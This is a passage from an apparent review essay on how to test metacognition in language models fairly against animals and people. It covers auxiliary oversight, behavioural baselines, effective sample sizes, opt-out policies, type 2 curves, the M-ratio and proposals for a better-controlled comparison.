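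Millière and Rathkopf call it "auxiliary oversight" to assume that a failure always shows a lack of ability when something else may have blocked it. They describe three kinds of obstacle in language models:

- **An extra demand in the task.** Hu and Frank tested whether models were sensitive to grammar. Asking a model whether "every child has studied" was a better sentence than "every child have studied" often gave worse results than comparing the probabilities it assigned to the two sentences. The question also required the model to make an explicit judgement about grammar.
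- **Too little computation.** One experimental model had to fill the gap in a sentence about putting glow sticks in jars, in which someone needed larger jars because the ____ were too big. After a few internal steps it favoured "jars", but with more steps it switched to the correct answer, "glow sticks".
- **Interference from another process.** Small networks trained on clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 makes 2, developed a general method for solving the problems. For a while they still made mistakes on new ones, because answers they had memorised earlier got in the way.

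Any failure could be explained away like this. Language models did worse on letter puzzles when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version also required counting, which the models did badly. If counting is the obstacle, a model with a tool that counts for it should solve the puzzles. A proposed obstacle should excuse a failure only if removing it improves performance, as it did with the long numbers.

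### When the mechanism is not human

Even when a model succeeds, a critic may dismiss the result because the model reached it differently from people. Millière and Rathkopf call this "mechanistic chauvinism". They imagine a model that has learned a general method of addition unlike the one people use. That model can still add, but one that had only memorised a huge table of sums could not, because it would fail on any sum missing from the table. Likewise, the image-recognition networks' reliance on texture matters because it fails when the picture changes slightly, not because it is unusual.

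Millière and Rathkopf also warn against including what a system is made of in the definition of an ability. If metacognition required neurons by definition, language models would lack it whatever the experiments showed.

Thomas Nagel's view of machine consciousness is close to this but not quite the same. *For Thomas Nagel, AI Consciousness Is “Just Ridiculous”* (Science and Culture, 2026) quotes a Wired interview in which Nagel rejected the idea that current or near-future AI systems might be conscious. He said that data centres have nothing physically in common with a nervous system, and that experience probably depends on certain kinds of physical processes. That hypothesis about experience could be true, but it has little bearing on metacognition, which is a separate question. Nagel also seems too confident, since nobody has established which features of a nervous system produce experience.

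### One result, misread in both directions

Suppose a language model is allowed to skip any of 100 questions. It answers 60 and gets 54 right. When the experimenters make it answer the other 40, it gets only 12 right, so it was good at telling which questions it could answer. They then find that a middle layer represents how evenly the model's probability is spread over the possible answers. When they alter that layer to represent a more even spread, without changing the most likely answer, the model skips more often.

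On Proust's account, a person's feeling of knowing depends partly on how soon an answer starts to come. A standard model that replies with a single token can't use that cue, because it goes through the same number of layers however hard the question is.

In Ackerman's study, the models' stated confidence usually followed their internal uncertainty less closely than their choices about whether to pass did. Someone prone to anthropomorphism might overlook this difference. If the model passes and says "I'm really not sure about this one," they might conclude that it felt doubt and expect other things that go with doubt in people, such as stated confidence that agrees with the choice to pass. A user who trusted the model's words because its choices were good could be badly misled.

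The model uses information about its own processing to control what it does, which is all that procedural metacognition requires. Objecting that it is "only" responding to a spread of probabilities would be mechanistic chauvinism. A better question is whether the signal still works on unfamiliar topics, where a memorised list of difficult subjects would not help. Demanding that the signal also catch errors the model makes every time would be anthropofabulation, because people's confidence in their perceptions also follows their consistency more closely than their accuracy.

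If post-training had taught the same model never to pass, its behaviour would show no sign of the signal. Concluding that the model had no such signal would be auxiliary oversight. But crediting the model with metacognition just because the middle layer still registers the spread would be too generous, since nothing would be using the information. The experimenters could tell the model that passing is acceptable, or reward it for passing, and see whether it passed on the right questions. If it did so without further practice, the ability was probably there already, but if it needed a lot of new training, the training may have created the ability.

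### Doubts about experience in animals and machines alike

Some comparative psychologists think that even a fair test of ability would reveal nothing about experience. Edward Wasserman, who has studied pigeons for more than 40 years, told Nautilus in November 2026 that he did not know what observation would let him decide whether an animal was conscious. In one of his experiments, pigeons could peck five buttons in any order. Over eight months, every bird produced all 120 possible sequences without settling on a few favourites. Wasserman suggested that varying one's behaviour, like mutation in evolution, helps when circumstances change.

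Wasserman applies the same caution to machines. He thinks pigeons and language models both learn by the law of effect, repeating responses that have brought reward and dropping those that have not. The comparison fits some post-training well but the earlier training on human text less well, because a pigeon learns from the consequences of its own pecks. A shared way of learning also can't settle whether pigeons or language models have experiences, since Wasserman thinks people learn by the law of effect too. In *The Siren Song of Animal Consciousness*, he argues that psychology has made progress by studying behaviour without theorising about minds.

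Wasserman's article appeared in the 2026 volume of Comparative Cognition and Behavior Reviews, in a section for sceptics about consciousness. Robert Hampton, who ran the macaque memory test, is another of these sceptics. In *Endorsing Nonhuman Consciousness Is Defensible Ethics but Dubious Science*, Hampton and Jackson argue that nobody has identified a testable effect of consciousness on behaviour, and that many complex behaviours seem to happen without it. For example, some people with damage to the brain's visual areas can avoid obstacles that they report not seeing. They still favour assuming consciousness generously when deciding how to treat animals, because wrongly denying it could lead to serious harm. This is consistent with their scepticism, since they can act on the possibility that animals are conscious without claiming to have shown it.

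Two other articles in the section respond to declarations that many animals are or may be conscious. Basile and Brown, in *Declaring Animal Consciousness Does Not Benefit Comparative Cognition*, say that such declarations overstate scant evidence and that animal welfare does not depend on them. Stahlman, in *Self-Awareness Is a Uniquely Human Problem*, argues that organisms learn to observe themselves only within a community that uses language, so only verbal organisms should be called conscious. That argument would exclude Hampton's macaques, however well they judged their memories. Its grounds for excluding a language model that people had trained to describe its own states are less clear, except that a model is not an organism.

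Other researchers think the sceptics give up too soon. Miller (2024) argues that comparative psychologists have a key role in studying consciousness, and that research on a wide range of species can help. Pepperberg, who studies grey parrots, accepts that her examples do not prove the birds are conscious, but thinks the examples should count as evidence alongside more direct tests. In *On consciousness in animals and in artificial intelligence*, Arshavsky (2026) agrees with the sceptics that behaviour alone cannot establish whether animals are conscious, but thinks understanding the mechanisms in their nervous systems could.

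## What can a language model's score be compared with?

A test's score has to be compared with something, even if the test is meant to measure only ability, not experience. Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that people who test language models should borrow the precautions of animal research. One is a proper control, which *Position* illustrates with Pavlov's dogs. The dogs salivated at a tone that had often come just before food. They may have learned to connect the two, or frequent feeding may have made them salivate at any sound. To find out which, an experimenter can play each dog two tones and pair only one of them with food. The dog's response to the other tone is a behavioural baseline, meaning what a subject does when the factor under test is absent.

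With animals, some of the baseline comes from ordinary observation. Gallup could count how often a chimpanzee touched its brow before he brought in the mirror. Experimenters also know much about what their subjects can do and want. According to *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019), animal experiments assume some basic functions, such as moving, recognising shapes and wanting the reward, or establish them first.

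Laboratory experimenters often also know the training history, which can change what a score means. *Position* describes pigeons that learned to match pictures. With a set of 24 pictures they memorised the right responses, but with sets of up to 768 they followed a general rule.

A language model does nothing until someone prompts it, so experimenters have no spontaneous behaviour to compare with its test results. Even an agent that works alone for hours is following instructions. Every baseline therefore has to come from other prompts. Outsiders also rarely know what the model's training contained.

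### Which thing is the subject?

A monkey tested on two different days is the same subject both times, but the subject of a language model's test is less clear. It could be the weights, which are the same in millions of simultaneous conversations. It could also be the assistant, which is the character that post-training produces, or a single conversation. Only the conversation retains anything from one trial to the next.

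What counts as the subject affects what a result can show. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, had GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 classify at least 10,000 sentences per task and rate their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. They put each sentence in a new conversation. The experiment makes sense if the subject is the weights together with a fixed prompt. Treating each conversation as a subject would leave only one answer per subject, which can't show whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In the Delegate Game, by contrast, each decision depends on a record of 50 earlier questions, so the subject has to include that record.

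A test result can be evidence about the character a language model is playing or about the model's weights. Llama said that text in the assistant's style was its own but denied writing what it had written as a pirate, which is evidence about a character. A probe that finds a signal of consistency in a model's activations provides evidence about the weights. Experimenters don't seem to need a general answer to which of these they are testing. They can specify the weights, the instructions, the sampling settings and whatever carries over between trials, and limit their claims to that combination.

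### How many subjects are 500 questions?

If a model gets half of 500 questions right, the margin of error is about four percentage points either way, so the score is a fairly precise estimate of how that model does on questions of that kind. But the sample is still one model, just as Hampton's sample was two macaques even though each did many trials.

Repeating the test on the same model doesn't solve the problem. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared 251 people with 2,099 runs of language models in two games that reward predicting an opponent, and counted each run as a participant. But two runs of GPT-5 with the same prompt differ only through chance and the course of the game, whereas two people also have different brains and histories. In one of the games, how often players switched moves varied more among people than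 among the runs of any one model.

A standard formula gives the number of independent subjects that *n* related ones are worth:

effective number = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

Here *r* is the correlation between members of the same group. If 50 runs of one model have a correlation of 0.8, they count as about 1.2 independent subjects for a claim about language models in general, but as many more for a claim about how that one model plays.

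Different models aren't fully independent. Ackerman's 17 models came from six companies, and models from one company probably share training data and methods. If four OpenAI models behave alike, the cause may be OpenAI's post-training rather than something common to language models. Even rival companies train on much of the same text, so there may be fewer than six independent cases.

### Points in place of food

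A macaque that bets badly loses tokens it could have exchanged for food, and in other tests a wrong answer brings a dull time-out. A language model is usually just told in a sentence that it will gain or lose points. In one of Ackerman's simpler games, a right answer gained a point, a wrong answer lost one, and passing left the score unchanged. To maximize its score, a model should have answered whenever its chance of being right was above a half. An animal experimenter would first have checked whether the points motivated the model.

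The closest check on whether points matter to a model is to change the stakes and see whether its choices change. Servajean and Servajean told their models that one of two answers carried a high risk. In most cases the models then needed stronger evidence before giving that answer, and GPT-5 did so on all three tasks. The description of the stakes evidently affected the models' choices, but following an instruction is enough to explain this, so the result doesn't show that points matter to a model in anything like the way food matters to a hungry monkey.

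That may be acceptable in a test of metacognition, which only requires the subject to have some reason to use what it can detect about itself. But nobody knows how strong that reason is. An experimenter can offer a reluctant monkey better food until it takes the test, whereas adding zeros to a number in a prompt may have no effect, or may have one because large numbers sound important.

### When only the wording changes

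When the prompt changed in irrelevant ways, Ackerman's models changed nearly 30% of their answers to the questions they kept. The Second Chance Game therefore needed a neutral condition.

*Position* shows how much a score can depend on the way an experimenter sets the task. The test was transitive inference, or working out that A is bigger than C from the facts that A is bigger than B and B is bigger than C. GPT-4o did it in several versions:

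| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Three or four letters | 100% |
| Animal names, in order of real size | 97% |
| Random strings of characters | 92% |
| Animal names, in reverse order of size | 78% |
| Words whose order the model had to learn from feedback | 40% |

In the last version, the prompt never mentioned size or order. The model saw two words at a time, picked one and was told whether its choice was correct. After 60 trials with neighbouring pairs from a list of seven words, it had to choose between words it had never seen together, and did no better than guessing.

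Rane and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o has no general ability to make such inferences. The results with reversed animal names suggest that its performance depended on what it already knew about animals. But the last version changes more than the wording, because the model also has to discover from feedback that there is an order. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, might have been able to reason about orders but failed to discover that there was one. The 40% is the relevant score for a comparison with pigeons, since nobody tells a pigeon that one thing is bigger than another, as the prompt told GPT-4o when it scored 100%.

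Even the score expected from guessing can be too low a baseline. Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, trained simple classifiers on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. The classifiers used features such as single words, pairs of words and measures of readability, so they could not reason about the questions. They still did well above chance on several benchmarks. The evidence that language models use the same features was inconclusive. On benchmarks where a classifier does well, a language model should at least beat the classifier before anyone credits it with the ability the benchmark is meant to test.

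### Which people?

Ackerman tested no people and lists a human comparison as future work. MirrorBench tested both people and models, but giving them the same task still leaves many differences between them uncontrolled.

In one of Sohail and colleagues' games, GPT-4.1 earned an average of 18.5 points per trial, far less than people did. When the prompt asked it to predict its opponent's move first, it averaged 27.8, and the difference from people was no longer statistically significant. The researchers did not give people that instruction, so in the second comparison the model had help that people did not. People were also told, wrongly, that they were playing against another person.

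A metacognition score also depends on the form of the response. In *Implicit manifestation of prospective metacognition in betting choices enhances its efficiency* (Nagamura, Onishi and colleagues, 2025), 204 people heard two short tunes, three seconds apart, and judged whether they matched. Before the second tune, about half said whether they remembered the first, and the rest placed a high or low bet on getting the answer right. The two groups were equally accurate, but after an adjustment for how well people did the task, the bets predicted success better than the reports did.

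Each person had only 72 trials, and the groups also received different feedback, with the betting group seeing points and the other group seeing only "correct" or "incorrect". Still, a language model that bets could score higher than people who report, or lower than people who bet, even if the two groups of people did not differ in self-monitoring.

The questions also have to suit both people and models. Most people would guess at nearly all of the graduate-level science questions in the Delegate Game, and a person who is always guessing has little to monitor. Specialists would do better, but the comparison would no longer be with people in general. It seems more sensible to give people and models different questions of the same type, chosen so that both get about three quarters of them right, than to use identical ones.

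### One signal, three scores

A subject that rarely declines may have a poor sense of when it will fail, or it may have a good one and be reluctant to decline. Suppose a subject answers 100 questions with four options each, and an internal signal sorts its answers into three groups:

| Confidence | Questions | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| Medium | 40 | 28 | 12 |
| High | 40 | 36 | 4 |

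What an experimenter sees depends on where the subject draws the line:

| Policy | Opt-out rate | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Decline none | 0% | 72% |
| Decline low | 20% | 80% |
| Decline low and medium | 60% | 90% |

All three subjects have the same signal, even though the one with 90% accuracy looks like the best judge of itself and the one that never declines looks like the worst.

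To measure the signal separately from the policy, researchers use a type 2 curve. Type 1 decisions are about the task, and type 2 decisions are about whether the type 1 decision was right. As *HMeta-d* explains, the curve is built by counting how often the subject gave each confidence rating when it was right and when it was wrong, then adding up the counts level by level. If only high ratings count as confident, the subject was confident in 36 of its 72 right answers (50%) and 4 of its 28 wrong ones (14%). If medium ratings count too, it was confident in 64 right answers (89%) and 16 wrong ones (57%). Each pair of percentages is a point on the graph, and the area under the line joining the two points to the bottom-left and top-right corners is about 0.74.

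Comparing every right answer with every wrong one gives the same figure. There are 72 × 28 = 2,016 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 1,200 of them, and the two tie in 576. Each tie counts as half, so the result is (1,200 + 288) / 2,016, or 0.74. Steyvers and Peters report 0.778 for GPT-3.5 on a multiple-choice test where it was also overconfident.

Each of the three policies can be rational. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns nothing and declining earns a fixed amount. If that amount is 0.3, answering every question gives the highest total. At 0.5, it is best to decline the low-confidence questions, and at 0.8, the medium-confidence ones too. An experimenter who doesn't know how much the subject values the reward can't tell from the opt-out rate whether the subject declines too rarely.

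### Models that will not hand over

Post-training seems to have given some language models a bias of this kind. Ackerman found that nearly all the models delegated more when the teammate was better, but some were strongly biased against delegating even when the teammate's record was perfect. A model has no reason to keep any question when its teammate is always right, however well it can judge itself.

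Ackerman scored this bias as follows:

bias = *F* × *a* − *D* × (1 − *a*)

Here *a* is the teammate's accuracy, *F* is the rate at which the model kept questions it had got wrong when answering alone, and *D* is the rate at which it delegated questions it had got right. The score gives more weight to *F* and less to *D* as the teammate's accuracy rises. A positive score means the model was too reluctant to delegate.

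Four OpenAI models each played with two question sets in two formats, and 15 of these 16 cases showed a significant bias towards answering. GPT-5 had the strongest bias. Grok 3, from xAI, leaned towards delegating. A pattern that follows the company so closely suggests that the bias comes from post-training, although Ackerman did not compare any model before and after post-training.

The bias also affects Ackerman's main measure, the correlation between a model's choices and its earlier results. In the example above, a model that declines all 20 low-confidence questions has a correlation of 0.36. If post-training makes it decline only five of them, two it would have got right and three it would have got wrong, the correlation falls to 0.16 even though the model's signal has not changed. GPT-5's weak result in the Delegate Game may therefore be a poor measure of how well it could judge its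 own answers.

One remedy is to pair the same model with a range of teammates, from very poor to perfect. The model should opt out at a different rate with each teammate, and the results together would trace its type 2 curve. A model that still answered every question itself would need a different test, such as rating its confidence after each answer.

### Allowing for skill at the task

The area under the type 2 curve doesn't depend on how freely a subject gives high ratings, but its weakness, according to *The future of metacognition research*, is that it depends on how good the subject is at the task. In the extreme case, described in *How to measure metacognition*, someone who guesses throughout a two-choice test gets about half the answers right by chance, and no amount of self-monitoring could reveal which ones.

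Signal detection theory offers a way to allow for this. Suppose a subject has to call sentences positive or negative. Each sentence produces some amount of internal evidence, and the evidence from the two kinds of sentence follows two overlapping bell curves of equal width. The subject says "positive" whenever the evidence passes a cut-off. The distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, is *d′*, and the position of the cut-off is *c*:

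*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

*H* is the share of positive sentences that the subject calls positive, *F* is the share of negative ones that it calls positive, and *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A subject with an *H* of 84% and an *F* of 16% has a *d′* of 2 and a *c* of 0. If it becomes more cautious about saying "positive" and its cut-off, *c*, moves to 0.6, *H* drops to 66% and *F* to 5%, but *d′* is still 2. When Servajean and Servajean described one answer as risky, GPT-5's cut-off was always more than 0.6 from the centre, on the cautious side.

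An ideal observer whose confidence depends only on how far the evidence lies from a central cut-off has a type 2 area of about 0.66 when its *d′* is 1 and about 0.80 when its *d′* is 2. It uses all the evidence it has in both cases, and its score is higher in the second only because the task is easier.

Meta-*d′* is the *d′* that an ideal observer would need to produce the confidence ratings the subject actually gave. Dividing it by the subject's real *d′* gives the M-ratio. A subject with a *d′* of 2 whose ratings look like those of an ideal observer with a *d′* of 1.5 has an M-ratio of 0.75, so its confidence reflects less information than its answers did. At a ratio of 1, none of that information is lost. Liu and colleagues explain that a ratio above 1 means the confidence draws on information beyond what drove the answer, which could happen if a person notices a slip just after responding.

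Servajean and Servajean measured the M-ratios of three models on three tasks: judging whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. The M-ratios ran from about 0.65 to 0.90, so all three models lost some information but kept a good deal. DeepSeek's confidence on the first task had a larger type 2 area than Mistral's on the second, but Mistral had the higher M-ratio. DeepSeek's task was easier for it, which inflated the area.

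### Where the ratio breaks down

The calculation assumes bell curves of equal width and needs a task with two possible answers, so it could not be applied unchanged to the 100 questions above, which have four options. Some researchers have used it on language models anyway. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) cites M-ratios for open-ended trivia questions.

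Cacioli (2026) explains in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* that an open-ended question offers no choice between two stimuli from which to calculate *d′*. If a researcher uses "right" and "wrong" instead of the two stimuli, both *d′* and meta-*d′* come from the same table of confidence against correctness, and the ratio of meta-*d′* to *d′* ends up close to 1 however well the model monitors itself. Cacioli had published such ratios and withdrew them.

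The replacement asks how much the confidence rating reduces uncertainty about whether the answer is right:

efficiency = *I*(correct; confidence) / *H*(correct)

Here *H*(correct) is the entropy of the results, which is highest when right and wrong answers are equally common, and *I* is how much knowing the confidence reduces that entropy. For the 100 questions above, the efficiency is about 0.14. Cacioli took confidence from token probabilities and found efficiencies from 0.15 to 0.30 in four small models answering trivia questions. Gemma 2, the most accurate of the four, had the least informative confidence.

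The M-ratio has faults even in two-choice tasks. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) compared 17 measures on data from people and found none that was clearly better. The M-ratio depended only weakly on skill at the task, but it was somewhat higher in people who tended to give high confidence ratings. Rahnev recommends at least 100 trials and a *d′* above 1, because the M-ratio is calculated by dividing by *d′* and is unstable when *d′* is small. When the same people were retested on other days, their M-ratios correlated at only 0.42, even with 400 trials each time, so one person's score from a single day is a poor standard of comparison for a model.

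*Dynamic influences on static measures of metacognition* reports that the M-ratio changes with how cautious people are, for instance when experimenters ask them to favour speed or accuracy. The amount of reasoning a language model does before it answers might similarly affect its M-ratio.

### A fairer comparison

The strongest design available now would give people and models the same two-choice task, with the same instructions, feedback and ways of responding, at a difficulty where each gets about 75% right. People, macaques and models that accept images could all judge whether a pattern of dots is dense or sparse. The macaques would have to learn the rules by trial and error, so at least one group of people and one set of models should learn them that way too.

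Each version of the test needs a control that changes only irrelevant wording or layout, to show how much the answers vary without a meaningful change. Experimenters should measure the opt-out rate at several levels of reward for declining, enough to plot a curve. They should test several model families and treat each family as one data point in any claim about language models in general. The same subjects should also bet on answers they have already given and try an unfamiliar task, because each kind of test has a different loophole. Experimenters should follow a failure with an easier version of the test, just as they follow a success with a harder one.

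Finally, the researchers should publish their predictions and analysis plan before they collect the data. In Cacioli's study, this made a later change of measure easy to see, but it didn't prevent mistakes. The study was preregistered for three of its four models, but the measure it had specified was unsuitable and had to be replaced. The program that marked the answers was also unfair to wordy models, rejecting 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. In the earlier version of the study, less accurate models always had more informative confidence. With corrected marks, that relationship weakened on one set of questions and disappeared on the other.

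Some differences would remain even if this experiment were perfectly designed. A model can judge 10,000 sentences without getting tired or remembering any of them, whereas people get bored and monkeys stop working for food once they are full. A macaque has years of experience of its own successes and failures, while a model was trained on people's descriptions of theirs. Researchers can't give the two the same history or ensure that a line of text is worth as much to a model as a peanut is to a macaque.

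Adult meerkats give their pups injured prey to practise on, and less of it as the pups grow up. *Position* explains that researchers call this "functional" teaching because nobody knows whether the adults represent what a pup has yet to learn. An M-ratio of 0.8 in both a person and GPT-5 would be evidence of functional metacognition in the same sense. It would mean that their confidence was about equally efficient, but it wouldn't show what kind of evidence each was using.
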